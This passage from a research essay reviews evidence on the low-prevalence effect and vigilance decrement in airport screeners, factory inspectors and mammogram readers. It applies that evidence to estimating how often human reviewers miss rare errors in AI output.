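The analysis included only low-prevalence conditions between 1% and 30%, and within that range the shift grew by about 0.054 for each percentage point of difference in prevalence. Taken literally, cutting prevalence from 2% to 0.1%, a difference of 1.9 percentage points, would add only 0.1 to the shift. The phone game results suggest a much larger effect, because they followed a logarithmic curve, on which a twentyfold drop in frequency is a large change.

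The ideal-observer rule agrees with the phone game. It depends on ln((1 − p)/p), where p is prevalence, which is 0 at 50% prevalence, 3.9 at 2% and 6.9 at 0.1%. Going from 2% to 0.1% should therefore move the criterion about three-quarters as far as going from 50% to 2%. A straight line fitted mostly to conditions between 2% and 5% is poor evidence against this. Until someone runs the experiment, the logarithmic version seems the better assumption for a safety argument, partly because theory supports it and partly because wrongly adopting it would give reviewers too little credit rather than too much.

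### People who never learn whether they were right

Feedback usually helps people improve, but when targets are rare, nearly all of it confirms that "absent" was correct. Each confirmation strengthens the expectation that the next display will be empty too.

Without feedback, the opposite can happen. In 2018 Levari and colleagues described prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen their idea of a target as targets become rare. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who check identity documents, recounts the best-known demonstration, in which people judged whether coloured dots were blue or purple. When blue dots became scarce, participants began to call some dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. The usual explanation is that people who keep giving the same answer without confirmation start to suspect they are overlooking something.

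This amounts to a looser criterion. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu and others in which people doing the same kind of task adopted a stricter criterion with feedback and a looser one without it. The pattern is weaker in other tasks. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions, rarity made people stricter when they received feedback. Without feedback that effect disappeared, and a slight shift the other way was not statistically reliable. People who had just completed a low-prevalence block with feedback also remained stricter in the next block.

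*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* examined the question in specialists, who had to tell cancerous blood cells from normal ones. Caruso and colleagues report that both experts and novices adopted a stricter criterion when they received feedback on rare targets, and that neither group's criterion changed significantly without feedback.

The low-prevalence effect can occur even when reviewers get no feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave none, and misses still rose from 10% to 31%. A message before each set of displays did tell their participants how common tools would be, but that can't be the whole explanation. Kosovicheva and colleagues also told drivers that hazards would be relatively rare, yet their effect depended on feedback after every clip. The difference may be due to the targets. A hammer is plainly a tool, but after a third of a second it is much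 less clear whether a car drifting towards the lane is a hazard, and the definition of a vague category can stretch more easily.

People who review AI output seldom learn whether an output they approved was wrong. *When experience does not promote expertise* explains that security work has the same problem, because a human screener would not be needed if anyone knew the right answer for each item. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the effect in real work. However, feedback does not seem to explain the whole effect. The average shift of 1.80 combines studies with and without feedback, and the shift is an estimated 0.97 larger in those with it. Even if almost all the studies had given feedback, those without it would still average a shift of roughly 0.8.

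The kind of error probably matters as well. A reviewer has no precise standard for whether a summary is misleading or a letter is tactful enough. As the AI improves, the reviewer may start objecting to drafts that would once have passed, and the number of reported problems could stay level while the real number fell. A payment to the wrong account is clearly an error, so concept change gives little reason to expect a reviewer to catch more such payments.

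Office reviewers also tend to get feedback on their objections but not on their approvals. None of these experiments reproduces that pattern. In one version of their experiment, Kosovicheva and colleagues tested the reverse by telling drivers only about the hazards they had missed.

### Watching the clock

Norman Mackworth built his clock to imitate the work of wartime radar operators. The hand moved about once a second, and a session typically lasted two hours. Early vigilance experiments often presented around 30 signals an hour. At one step a second, fewer than one step in a hundred would be a target, so these observers were watching for rare events as well as for a long time.

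Mackworth's finding that detection fell after the first half hour has held up in many other tasks, but the timing varies. According to earlier research summarised in *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline usually occurs within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, and comes sooner when the task is difficult. The decline does not always occur. Peltier and Becker gave their students a 15-minute test that involved pressing a button whenever an X followed an A. On average, the students scored about two percentage points higher in the last quarter than in the first.

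The meta-analysis by See and colleagues (1995) remains the main source of evidence about which tasks cause a loss of sensitivity. It covered studies published between 1980 and 1992 and compared sensitivity in the first and last periods of the session for each condition. Sensory tasks involve a physical change, such as a brighter light, and symbolic tasks involve letters or digits. The following averages come from Klein and Feltmate, with the number of conditions in brackets.

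| What the observer compares | Slow events | Fast events |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory, everything in view | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Symbolic, everything in view | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |
| Sensory, against memory | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Symbolic, against memory | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |

The table only partly supports the textbook claim that fast events make the decrement worse. In See and colleagues' regression, the predicted loss grew steeply with speed for symbolic tasks with everything in view and for sensory tasks that relied on memory, but shrank slightly for the other two kinds of task. The slow column also contains only 26 conditions, against 110 in the fast column, so most of this evidence comes from a pace that hardly anyone would choose for reading documents.

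These effect sizes describe only sensitivity. In 1977 the psychologist John Swets reviewed about 30 applications of signal detection theory to vigilance, roughly half of them industrial. He found that observers consistently became stricter about reporting a target over time, which often explained the whole decline in detections. Where sensitivity (d′) fell significantly, it fell by about 20%. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) describes a similar argument from recent research, that motivation and effort lead people to become stricter.

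The decrement is also larger when signals are brief, which may be the most useful finding for AI review. Donald Broadbent surveyed the research in *Decision and Stress* and concluded that detections do not decline over a session if the signal stays in place until the observer responds. A double step of the clock is gone in a second, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss it. An error in a draft stays on the page, so a reader whose attention lapses can still catch it by going back over the lines that passed in the meantime. A reviewer who watches an AI agent's actions scroll past in real time lacks that protection, much like Mackworth's observers.

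Feedback seems to help with long watches, although it makes the low-prevalence effect worse. Mackworth found that telling observers how they were doing could reduce or remove the vigilance decrement. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* (2026) reports an 18-minute test with 900 trials, one every 1.2 seconds. Between the first and last blocks, sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with periodic feedback. People who received feedback also became less strict than those who didn't.

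The two results may not conflict, because the feedback came in different forms. An occasional score shows people that somebody cares about their performance and may make them more alert, whereas people who see "correct" after every item mainly learn how rare targets are. Caruso and colleagues found no larger criterion shift with feedback at the end of each block, but all six of those comparisons came from one publication, so this is only a hint.

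### What volunteers cannot stand in for

The stakes in these experiments were low. Fleck and Mitroff offered $15 or course credit and asked people to treat the tools as dangerous items at an airport, but missing one harmed nobody. Participants who answered faster also finished sooner, so a student facing 1,000 displays with 20 tools among them had a good reason to hurry. A screener on a fixed shift gains much less by hurrying, though a clerk with a daily quota may have the same reason to hurry as the student.

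Reviewers at work also have more control over their pace than participants in these experiments. In most vigilance experiments, the next event arrives whether or not the observer is ready. Prevalence experiments usually let people decide when to move on, but each decision takes a few seconds and the only possible answers are yes and no. A reviewer at work can reread a paragraph, look up a figure, ask a colleague or leave a doubtful case until later. These options might help reviewers catch many errors they would otherwise miss, but they also let reviewers put off checking altogether, which a laboratory task seldom allows.

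Years of practice are the hardest thing to reproduce in a laboratory. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, which is some reason to think that training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. The evidence from radiologists is less uniform, and Fleck and Mitroff cite a 2003 study in which prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately readers detected disease. Professionals in an experiment also know that researchers have chosen the images and planted something to find. Most laboratory sessions last an hour or two, so they mainly test people who have only just learned that targets are rare. Someone who has known it for ten years may have found faster and better ways to search, or may have stopped expecting to find anything.

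## Airport screeners and factory inspectors at work

Airport screeners resemble the insurance clerk more than student volunteers do, because they search for rare things for a living, often for years, and a miss could lead to deaths. In *Prevalence Effects in Newly Trained Airport Checkpoint Screeners* (2013), Wolfe and colleagues tested whether screeners also miss more threats when threats are rare. The 125 newly trained screeners, from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), searched simulated bags as part of their final evaluation after training. Half the bags in the fourth of five blocks contained a threat, compared with at most 5% in the other blocks. The screeners detected a larger share of the threats when threats were common, just as volunteers do.

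Rarity may not explain the whole difference. The screeners received no feedback in the first three blocks. In the fourth, they were told whether each answer was right, and they had also had more practice by then. They were also beginners. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, new TSA screeners need 40 hours of classroom training and 60 hours on the job before they may screen passengers. The experiment shows that this much training does not remove the effect, but ten years at a checkpoint might change how people search.

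Experienced screeners are harder to study, because nobody knows how many threats get past them. INFORMS's *New Research Finds the TSA May Have Missed Thousands of Firearms* describes how a researcher named Jacobson estimated that officers missed as many as 4,600 guns in carry-on bags at American checkpoints from 2014 to 2016. That number depends on his assumption that officers were finding guns only in the standard lanes and not in the PreCheck lanes.

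### Fictional threats in real bags

Many airports get round this problem with threat image projection, which adds fictional threats to the X-ray images of real bags. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes software that inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the image again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives. When a screener lets a fictional threat pass, the system records a miss.

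An airport can therefore calculate a miss rate for each screener, which the insurer cannot do for its clerk. Screeners typically detect 80–90% of the fictional threats, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many European airports, screeners who score below a minimum must take remedial training and pass an image test before returning to work.

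A score based on a few fictional threats depends heavily on luck, because some are much harder to see than others. Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million of these events from 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They measured reliability, the proportion of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners. About 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them. A standard formula predicts how reliability grows with more data. If a test has reliability r, one k times as long has reliability

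kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Test specialists recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person tested. Reaching 0.8 would take about 170 fictional threats, and reaching 0.9 would take nearly 390. At this airport, 2.9% of bags contained a fictional threat, so a screener had to inspect about 3,450 bags to see 100. A screener who missed 15 of those 100 could still have a true miss rate anywhere between about 9% and 23%.

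Some fictional threats also look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from the airport where they worked. After correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, they found that 34% looked technically wrong or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65% of images in which the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag. Screeners at this airport detected 88% of fictional threats overall. In the worst case, they caught all of the odd-looking threats and only about 82% of the rest, which would make their miss rate 18% for convincing threats, compared with 12% overall. The true rate for convincing threats may be lower, because an odd-looking threat can still be hard to see.

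False alarms are harder to count, because a bag that a screener flags when no fictional threat is present may still contain a real bottle of water or penknife. Some systems for checked luggage avoid this problem by showing complete stored images of bags, including bags known to be harmless. An airport with such a system can measure both the hit rate and the false alarm rate, and so distinguish a change in criterion from a loss of sensitivity.

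The largest limitation of the system's records is that they cannot show how many threats screeners would miss if the software stopped inserting them. Real bombs are extremely rare, but the system makes threats appear in two or three bags out of a hundred and gives screeners feedback on them. Some American airports switched the system off for long periods between 2009 and 2012 because it didn't work with new X-ray machines, but that also ended the record of hits and misses. Whether inserted threats raise detection is a separate question that needs experiments.

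An insurer could measure its clerk in the same way. If it planted errors at the airport's rate of 2.9%, the clerk would see about 12 a day among 400 decisions, and 100 in about nine working days. But the AI is wrong only once in a thousand decisions, so planting would make errors about thirty times as common. The insurer would learn how often the clerk misses errors when roughly 3% of decisions are wrong. It could use that figure in a safety argument if it kept planting errors at the same rate, but it would have much less reason to trust the figure after it stopped.

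### What undercover agents got through

US authorities also send people through checkpoints with hidden weapons or fake explosives. The published results are alarming:

| Year | Where | Attempts | Share that got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Los Angeles | 70 | 75% |
| 2006 | Chicago O'Hare | 75 | 60% |
| 2015 | US airports | 70 | 96% |
| 2017 | US airports | not published | about 80% |

The 2006 figures come from Police Magazine (2007) and the 2015 figure from AirlineRatings' *Disturbing data*. For 2017, International Airport Review relied on an unnamed source quoted by ABC News, because the government classified the report.

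The rarity of threats may contribute to such figures, but these tests can't show by how much. The testers didn't repeat the same attempts under conditions where threats were common, which is the comparison a prevalence experiment needs. GAO notes that the 2015 testers probed the checkpoint's technology and procedures as well as the screeners. John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the tests, blamed "a combination of technology failures and human error". If an agent hides an object where the machine can't show it, even an attentive screener will miss it. Researchers still sometimes mention such figures alongside the low-prevalence effect as if one explained the other. Peltier and Becker, for instance, say that baggage screeners miss up to 95% of targets and that this mirrors what happens in the laboratory.

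There is another reason to doubt that rarity accounts for most of the failures. A screener doesn't know in advance whether a gun on the screen is fictional, planted by an agent or carried by a real attacker, so all three arrive in a stream with the same overall prevalence. If screeners catch most fictional guns but miss most of what agents carry, the general rarity of threats probably doesn't explain the gap. The agents' items may be better hidden, the fictional ones may look fake, or the failure may happen somewhere other than the X-ray screen. Rarity could still matter in a narrower way if agents use a type of bomb or hiding place that screeners almost never see, as with the rarest items in the phone game.

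Buser and colleagues compared 474 screeners' scores on fictional threats with their results in nearly 1,200 undercover tests, which used real hidden objects, and found that the scores predicted the results. Mitroff and colleagues had earlier found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another. A positive relationship means that the scores help identify the better screeners, but someone who catches 88% of fictional threats won't necessarily catch 88% of real ones.

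Tests can also be too easy if the people being tested recognise them. Besides its tougher "red team" exercises, the TSA had its local staff run about 6,500 undercover tests a year. In 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat the local tests at 40 airports. GAO reported that screeners did worse on the contractor's tests, so the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. TSA officials suspected that local testers had trouble staying anonymous. Staff at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted said they had difficulty finding people whom the screeners wouldn't recognise, and one smaller airport used new hires, National Guard members and FBI personnel. The difference shrank after headquarters began discussing the results with local managers. An employer that plants errors in AI output could have the same problem if reviewers learn to recognise the planted ones.

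### Twenty minutes or an hour

Under the European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2015/1998, people who screen cabin baggage should normally review X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least 10 minutes away from them. They may do other work during those 10 minutes. The rule applies only while images arrive without interruption.

Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) say that the 20-minute figure doesn't rest on clear empirical evidence about how long screeners can sustain their performance. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, say it is believed to come from vigilance research, but cite only a personal communication from an airport security expert. If the belief is right, the rule for baggage screeners is based on Mackworth's clock test and later tests like it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues make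 a similar complaint about cervical screening, where some rules require a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

Few researchers have looked for a vigilance decrement in people doing their real jobs. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found 608 studies of the decrement in the medical database Medline but list only four from real work before their own. Two of the four concerned radar operators. One, from wartime, found that detection fell after about 30 minutes of searching for submarines and 45 minutes for aircraft, but the brief report omits even the number of operators. The other mixed simulated signals into live air traffic for 16 operators and found no decline. The list probably should have included Meuter and Lacherez, who analysed an airport's own records in 2016.

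Meuter and Lacherez analysed airport screeners' responses to fictional threats during sessions of up to 30 minutes. The hit rate did not change with time overall, or when bags came slowly. When screeners analysed more than 5.4 images a minute, the median rate at the airport studied, their hit rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30, which means the share of threats they missed rose from 6% to 13%.

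The 2023 study by Buser and colleagues is the most direct test of the 20-minute rule. The researchers randomly assigned screeners at an international airport to continue with 20-minute sessions or to work for up to 60 minutes, and analysed the 41 who completed at least eight sessions. Aviation authorities allowed the experiment on condition that the team monitored detection and stopped it if it endangered security. The study ran for 18 weeks and covered about 436,000 images, 2.2% of which contained a fictional threat. All the screeners worked in a quiet room away from the passengers.

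| | Up to 60 minutes | 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Screeners | 22 | 19 |
| Average session | 34.7 min | 20.8 min |
| Fictional threats missed | 14.5% | 14.3% |
| Bags sent for a manual search | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Average time per image | 3.6 s | 3.8 s |

The miss rates are almost identical, but individual screeners varied so much that the true averages could easily differ by four percentage points in either direction. The groups also differed less than the design suggests, because the longer sessions lasted only 35 minutes on average. Screeners could stop early if they felt tired or unable to concentrate, and they ended 129 of 1,170 sessions for reasons of their own, so the late minutes in the data come disproportionately from people who still felt able to continue. This is good evidence for letting screeners decide when to stop, within an hour, but weaker evidence for making everyone work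 the full hour.

In the longer sessions, the number of images per minute affected the hit rate, as Meuter and Lacherez had also found. In Buser and colleagues' statistical model, the hit rate at a high workload fell from about 87% early in a session to 81% late in it, where early and late mean one standard deviation before and after the average time. At a low workload, it stayed at 87–88%. Only 15% of images came at a workload the researchers counted as high, so preventing such periods would have raised the airport's overall hit rate very little. Differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hits as time, workload, time of day and date combined.

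As a session went on, the screeners also decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search, at every workload. Buser and colleagues argue that this fits neither underload theory, which predicts the worst lapses when there is little to do, nor resource depletion, since tired people should not get faster. They prefer Rubinstein's 2020 theory that people save effort during a long search by working faster and reporting fewer targets. This resembles Lijo's model of checking as a cost. However, the airport didn't record whether the bags sent for a search contained anything prohibited, so it is impossible to tell from the data whether the screeners' criterion became stricter or their sensitivity fell.

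Experiments with professional screeners suggest that their criterion for calling a bag a threat changes as they work. In a 2007 laboratory study, Ghylin and colleagues compared four consecutive hours of screening and found that hits, false alarms and decision times were all lower after the first hour. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger had professionals do an hour-long simulated task in which one bag in eight contained a threat, and found that the false alarm rate fell after the first 20 minutes. They found no decline in detection over the hour, with or without breaks, although screeners who worked without breaks reported more distress.

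These results offer little evidence that detection drops sharply after 20 minutes. In the 2023 study, 15 screeners who had worked the longer sessions said that about 32 minutes was ideal and that continuing became difficult after about 39. Buser and colleagues suggest that 30 to 40 minutes might be acceptable if other airports confirm their results.

Airport screening also differs from the clerk's job in ways that may help screeners. In the longer sessions, screeners viewed about seven images a minute for 3.6 seconds each, so they spent less than half their time judging bags. They also had an easy way to deal with doubt. Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019), in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, explain that a screener may reject a bag simply because its contents overlap too much to rule out a threat, and a colleague then searches it.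 The screeners in the field study sent about one bag in nine to be searched, or nearly one a minute, whereas the clerk objects twice a day. A clerk who could send a doubtful decision to a colleague for a quick check might object more often.

For AI review, workload may be a more useful warning than shift length. As an AI system improves, a manager may decide that each reviewer can handle more of its output. If the insurer raised the clerk's quota from 400 decisions a day to 800, errors would be no more common, but the clerk would have 36 seconds for each decision instead of 72. The airport studies don't show how fast a clerk could work before missing more errors, because judging a suitcase and reading a claim are such different tasks. But they suggest that the insurer should test the clerk at the new pace before worrying about the exact length of the shift.

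### Inspectors on the factory floor

Factories have long had a practical interest in rare defects, because inspectors have fewer defects to find as production improves. Douglas Harris reported in *Effect of Defect Rate on Inspection Accuracy* (1968) that accuracy declined as defects became rarer, decades before Wolfe's group made the low-prevalence effect well known.

In *An Industrial Study of the Effects of Feedback and Fault Density on Inspection Performance* (1973), Drury and Addison found that working inspectors caught a larger share of faults when faults were more common. When the inspectors heard sooner about the faults they had passed, they missed about half as many. In the laboratory, feedback after every trial makes the low-prevalence effect worse, but these inspectors were hearing about their misses. The result is encouraging for AI review if someone finds the missed errors soon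 enough to tell the reviewer.

Judi See of Sandia National Laboratories ran one of the larger recent tests of professional inspectors. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* (2015), 82 inspectors from the American nuclear weapons programme examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts but also 35% of the good ones. See concluded that they were not vastly better at catching defects than the industry average of about 80%, even though they rejected far more good parts than is usual.

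The inspectors' hit rate almost matches that of the airport screeners, but the two groups differed greatly in how well they told bad items from good ones. The inspectors had a d′ of about 1.4 and a criterion slightly to the left of the midpoint, so they leaned towards rejecting. The screeners who worked the longer sessions caught 85.5% of fictional threats while sending only 11.3% of bags for a search, which implies a d′ of at least 2.3. The difference may reflect the difficulty of the parts more than the skill of the people, but either way, a safety argument that quoted only an 85% detection rate would hide it. If 1% of parts were defective, the inspectors would reject about 41 good parts for every bad one. A factory would soon press them to reject fewer, and the stricter criterion would raise their miss rate above 15%.

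See could calculate both error rates because she knew which parts were defective. But to measure detection with only 140 parts, the set needs a much higher proportion of defects than a good production line has. At a defect rate of one in a thousand, most sets of that size would contain none. The 85% figure therefore comes from inspectors who were finding defects regularly, and it can't safely be applied to a line where they find one a month.

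Employers without a known set of defects often have a second person recheck the work, but this tends to understate the first person's miss rate. Suppose the clerk catches 70 of 100 errors, and a colleague who rechecks everything the clerk approved also catches 70%, or 21 of the remaining 30. The employer then counts 91 errors and 21 misses, a miss rate of 23% instead of the true 30%. If the colleague overlooks the same subtle errors as the clerk, the recorded rate will be even lower. Planted errors avoid this problem because the employer knows how many there are, but they make errors more common and may not resemble the AI's own mistakes.

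## Mammogram readers in clinical practice

Testers can plant known errors slowly enough that errors stay rare. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) used this approach at a large American teaching hospital to test whether radiologists miss more breast cancers because cancer is rare among the women they screen.

Birdwell, a radiologist, picked mammograms (breast X-rays) from 100 women. Fifty showed a cancer, including some cancers that an earlier reader had missed but that were visible in hindsight. The other 50 women stayed free of cancer for at least two more years. The team gave the cases fictitious names and record numbers and, over nine months, slipped them in among the mammograms that 14 specialists were reading for the hospital. Each case went to only one specialist. The radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried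 to file an abnormal report on it. None of them reported recognising a planted case.

At this pace, the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, which implies roughly 7,000 ordinary mammograms over the nine months. If the team had planted all 100 cases in one week, about 18% of that week's women would have had cancer, and the radiologists would surely have noticed. But prevalence still tripled, and under the ideal-observer rule, a drop from 1% to 0.3% moves the criterion about a quarter as far as a drop from 50% to 1%. Radiologists may therefore miss somewhat more cancers when no cases are planted.

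Nine months after the planting ended, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 cases in about three hours, knowing it was an experiment.

| | Clinic, about 1% prevalence | Laboratory, 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy women flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| c | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The last two rows are calculated from the first two with the standard formulas. The difference in misses is statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms is not. The clinic missed 15 cancers. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were detectable.

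The criterion was stricter in the clinic, as in most prevalence experiments, but d′ was also lower. If only the criterion had changed, the false alarm rate in the clinic would have been about 10% instead of 20%. The radiologists may also have searched less thoroughly there, or 50 healthy women may be too few to measure the false alarm rate well.

The two conditions differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues explain that the ideal experiment is impossible, because radiologists would immediately know that a clinic with 10% cancers wasn't normal, and a laboratory test at 1% would require thousands of normal cases. They argue that motivation can't explain the result, since people should try harder when the patients seem real, but interruptions or the pressure of a day's workload could still have contributed. They also couldn't control who read which case, so they had to treat the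 whole practice as a single observer. The pattern was similar when they counted only the six radiologists who took part in both conditions.

With 50 cancers, the 95% confidence interval for the clinic's miss rate runs from about 19% to 44%. The set also included cancers that earlier readers had missed, so 30% isn't an estimate for ordinary screening. The ratio of the clinic's miss rate to the rate at 50% prevalence is more useful for a safety argument. An analyst who tested these radiologists at 50% prevalence and used the resulting miss rate for the clinic would have understated misses by a factor of two and a half.

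An insurer could copy the design by planting 50 errors among the 75,000 decisions that a clerk reviews in nine months, which would raise the error rate from 0.1% to about 0.17%. This would give a rough estimate of the clerk's miss rate under near-normal conditions.

### Experiments that found little effect

Several earlier and later experiments with radiologists found no clear harm from rarity. In the best known, published by Gur and colleagues in 2003 and cited by Fleck and Mitroff, 14 readers looked for three kinds of chest disease at five levels of prevalence. The study found no difference in the area under their receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves. An ROC curve plots a reader's hit rate against the false alarm rate as the criterion moves from strict to lax. The area under it is 1 for a perfect reader and 0.5 for someone who guesses. A reader who only becomes stricter moves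 down the same curve, so the area stays the same while the miss rate rises. The 2003 result therefore agrees with the pooled finding of Caruso and colleagues that rarity doesn't change sensitivity (the ability to tell targets from non-targets), but it doesn't rule out that readers missed more disease when it was rare.

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The Prevalence Effect in a Laboratory Environment*, reanalyzed the same data to see how confident readers were that each disease was present. Their confidence changed with prevalence, which Evans and colleagues treat as consistent with a criterion shift. But readers were, unexpectedly, more confident that a disease was present when it was rarer, by about the same amount for patients with and without it. This looks more like the concept change seen in people who get no feedback than like the usual low-prevalence effect, though it may have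 another cause.

Reed, Ryan and colleagues changed only what radiologists expected. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, they showed 22 experienced radiologists the same 30 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal, after leading them to expect different numbers of abnormal images. Accuracy did not change significantly. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, which reanalysed this experiment and a similar one, reported that radiologists who expected nine abnormal images spent 8–10 seconds on each normal one, while those who expected 22 spent 17–18 seconds. Since the shorter searches did not measurably reduce accuracy, the results suggest that some of the extra time was unnecessary, at least for these images.

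These manipulations were mild. Expecting nine abnormal images in 30 instead of 22 should affect an ideal observer only about 40% as much as a drop in prevalence from 50% to 1%, and a study with 22 readers could easily miss the effect. In *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016) told 13 radiologists to expect abnormalities in 20%, 50% or 80% of videos of the inside of the colon. They found no significant differences in how the radiologists searched, but even 20% is far above any prevalence seen in screening.

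*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013) reports results that are harder to dismiss, because the study varied the actual prevalence of three kinds of lesion from 2% to 40%. Novices missed all three equally often and radiologists missed more of the most common kind, so the usual increase in misses at low prevalence did not appear. The lesions may have differed in other ways, though, and anyone looking for a lesion with 40% prevalence finds something every few images.

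In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur's group also found that nine radiologists performed better overall in the clinic than when they reread the same mammograms in a laboratory. This makes it less likely that the laboratory setting by itself improved the performance of Evans's radiologists. But the laboratory set included extra cancers, so making cancer common didn't raise overall performance in that study either.

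Evans and colleagues tested the condition most like AI review, in which experts have known for years that targets are rare and don't know they are being tested. This similarity is a reason to give their result more weight than its size alone would justify, but it gives less support to any exact multiplier.

### Reading the batch backwards

In England, two readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for further tests. Other readers usually settle disagreements. Mammograms are grouped into batches of about 35 women, and both readers normally go through a batch in the same order. If their attention fades during a batch, both will be less attentive when they reach the women at the end.

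Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, found a hint that recall rates change as readers work. In four years of records from one centre, seven readers recalled more women in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, then tested a simple remedy in a randomised trial of 37,688 batches from 1.19 million women at 46 centres. For half the batches, the second reader worked in the opposite order to the first, so that any lapses would fall on different women. Both readers worked backwards through some of the same-order batches so that they could not guess which group a batch was in.

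The centres detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the two readers viewed the mammograms in opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The researchers had hoped for one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The confidence interval for the difference, −0.02 to 0.04 points, excludes a benefit of that size. Reversing the order didn't increase disagreements between readers either. At 30 of the centres, the second reader might have seen the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that hid it.

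This is good evidence against a steep decline within a batch. But 40 cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, about as long as the vigilance decrement often takes to develop in the laboratory, so the trial alone provides little evidence about longer sessions.

### Two hundred women without a break

Because many readers work through several batches in a row, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could use the trial's records for their 2024 study of longer sessions. The study covered the mammograms of 1,069,566 women and the work of 360 qualified readers. For each decision by a first reader, they counted how many women's mammograms that reader had examined since their last break, defined as 20 minutes without entering a decision. They followed these sequences for up to 200 women, which takes about two hours at the median pace of 36 seconds each.

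Screening found cancer in 8,761 of the women, or 0.82%. Another 2,046 women developed symptoms and were diagnosed with cancer within three years. Counting these later cancers lets the study detect cases that both readers missed, although some of the tumours had probably grown since the screening.

| Women examined since the last break | Share recalled | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 4.66% | 73.7 s |
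| 100 | 3.69% | 60.6 s |
| 200 | 3.24% | 55.1 s |

Readers recalled fewer women and worked faster as the session went on, but their detection of cancer did not fall significantly. In a programme that screens two million women a year, lowering the recall rate from its level at the start of a session to its level at the end would spare about 28,400 women unnecessary tests. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that screening programmes should let readers examine up to 200 women's mammograms without a break.

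The drop in recalls doesn't seem to come from differences between the women. Where the two readers worked in opposite orders, one reader's late cases were the other's early ones, yet both recalled fewer women as they went along. The drop also remained among sessions that reached the same minimum length, so it doesn't result from quick readers choosing long sessions. A tired reader could still stop early, so the late cases, as at the airport, come from readers who felt able to go on.

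The finding on detection is less certain than the number of women suggests, because fewer than one in a hundred had a cancer to find. The model estimates that every five further women multiply the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998, with a confidence interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over the 38 such steps between the 10th woman and the 200th, this compounds to a fall in the odds of about 7%, with an interval from a fall of 20% to a rise of 3%. The study therefore rules out a very large decline in detection, but not a modest one.

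### A small fall in Norway

In *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021) found that the share of cancers radiologists in Norway caught declined modestly over a reading session. They analysed nearly three million readings by 148 radiologists, covering 610,104 women. In their model, a radiologist caught 88.6% of cancers at the 10th position in a session, 87.7% at the 60th and 84.8% at the 200th. The false alarm rate fell from 5.2% to 3.8%.

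A change of criterion accounts for nearly all of this. In the Norwegian data, d′ is 2.8 at both the 10th and the 200th position, while the criterion, c, rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

The two studies' results are also more similar than their conclusions suggest. Norwegian radiologists' cancer detection rate fell by about 10%, from 4.0 to 3.6 per thousand readings, between the 10th and 200th positions. That is close to the English estimate of 7% and well inside the English interval. The main difference is that the Norwegian study had enough readings for a small fall to be statistically significant.

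The miss rates in the Norwegian data are too low because Backmann and colleagues counted a miss only when the other radiologist flagged the cancer, and they left out cancers that appeared between screenings. If both radiologists became stricter about what to flag late in a session and passed the same tumour, the study did not record a miss. An employer who relies on a colleague's recheck to count misses will undercount them in the same way.

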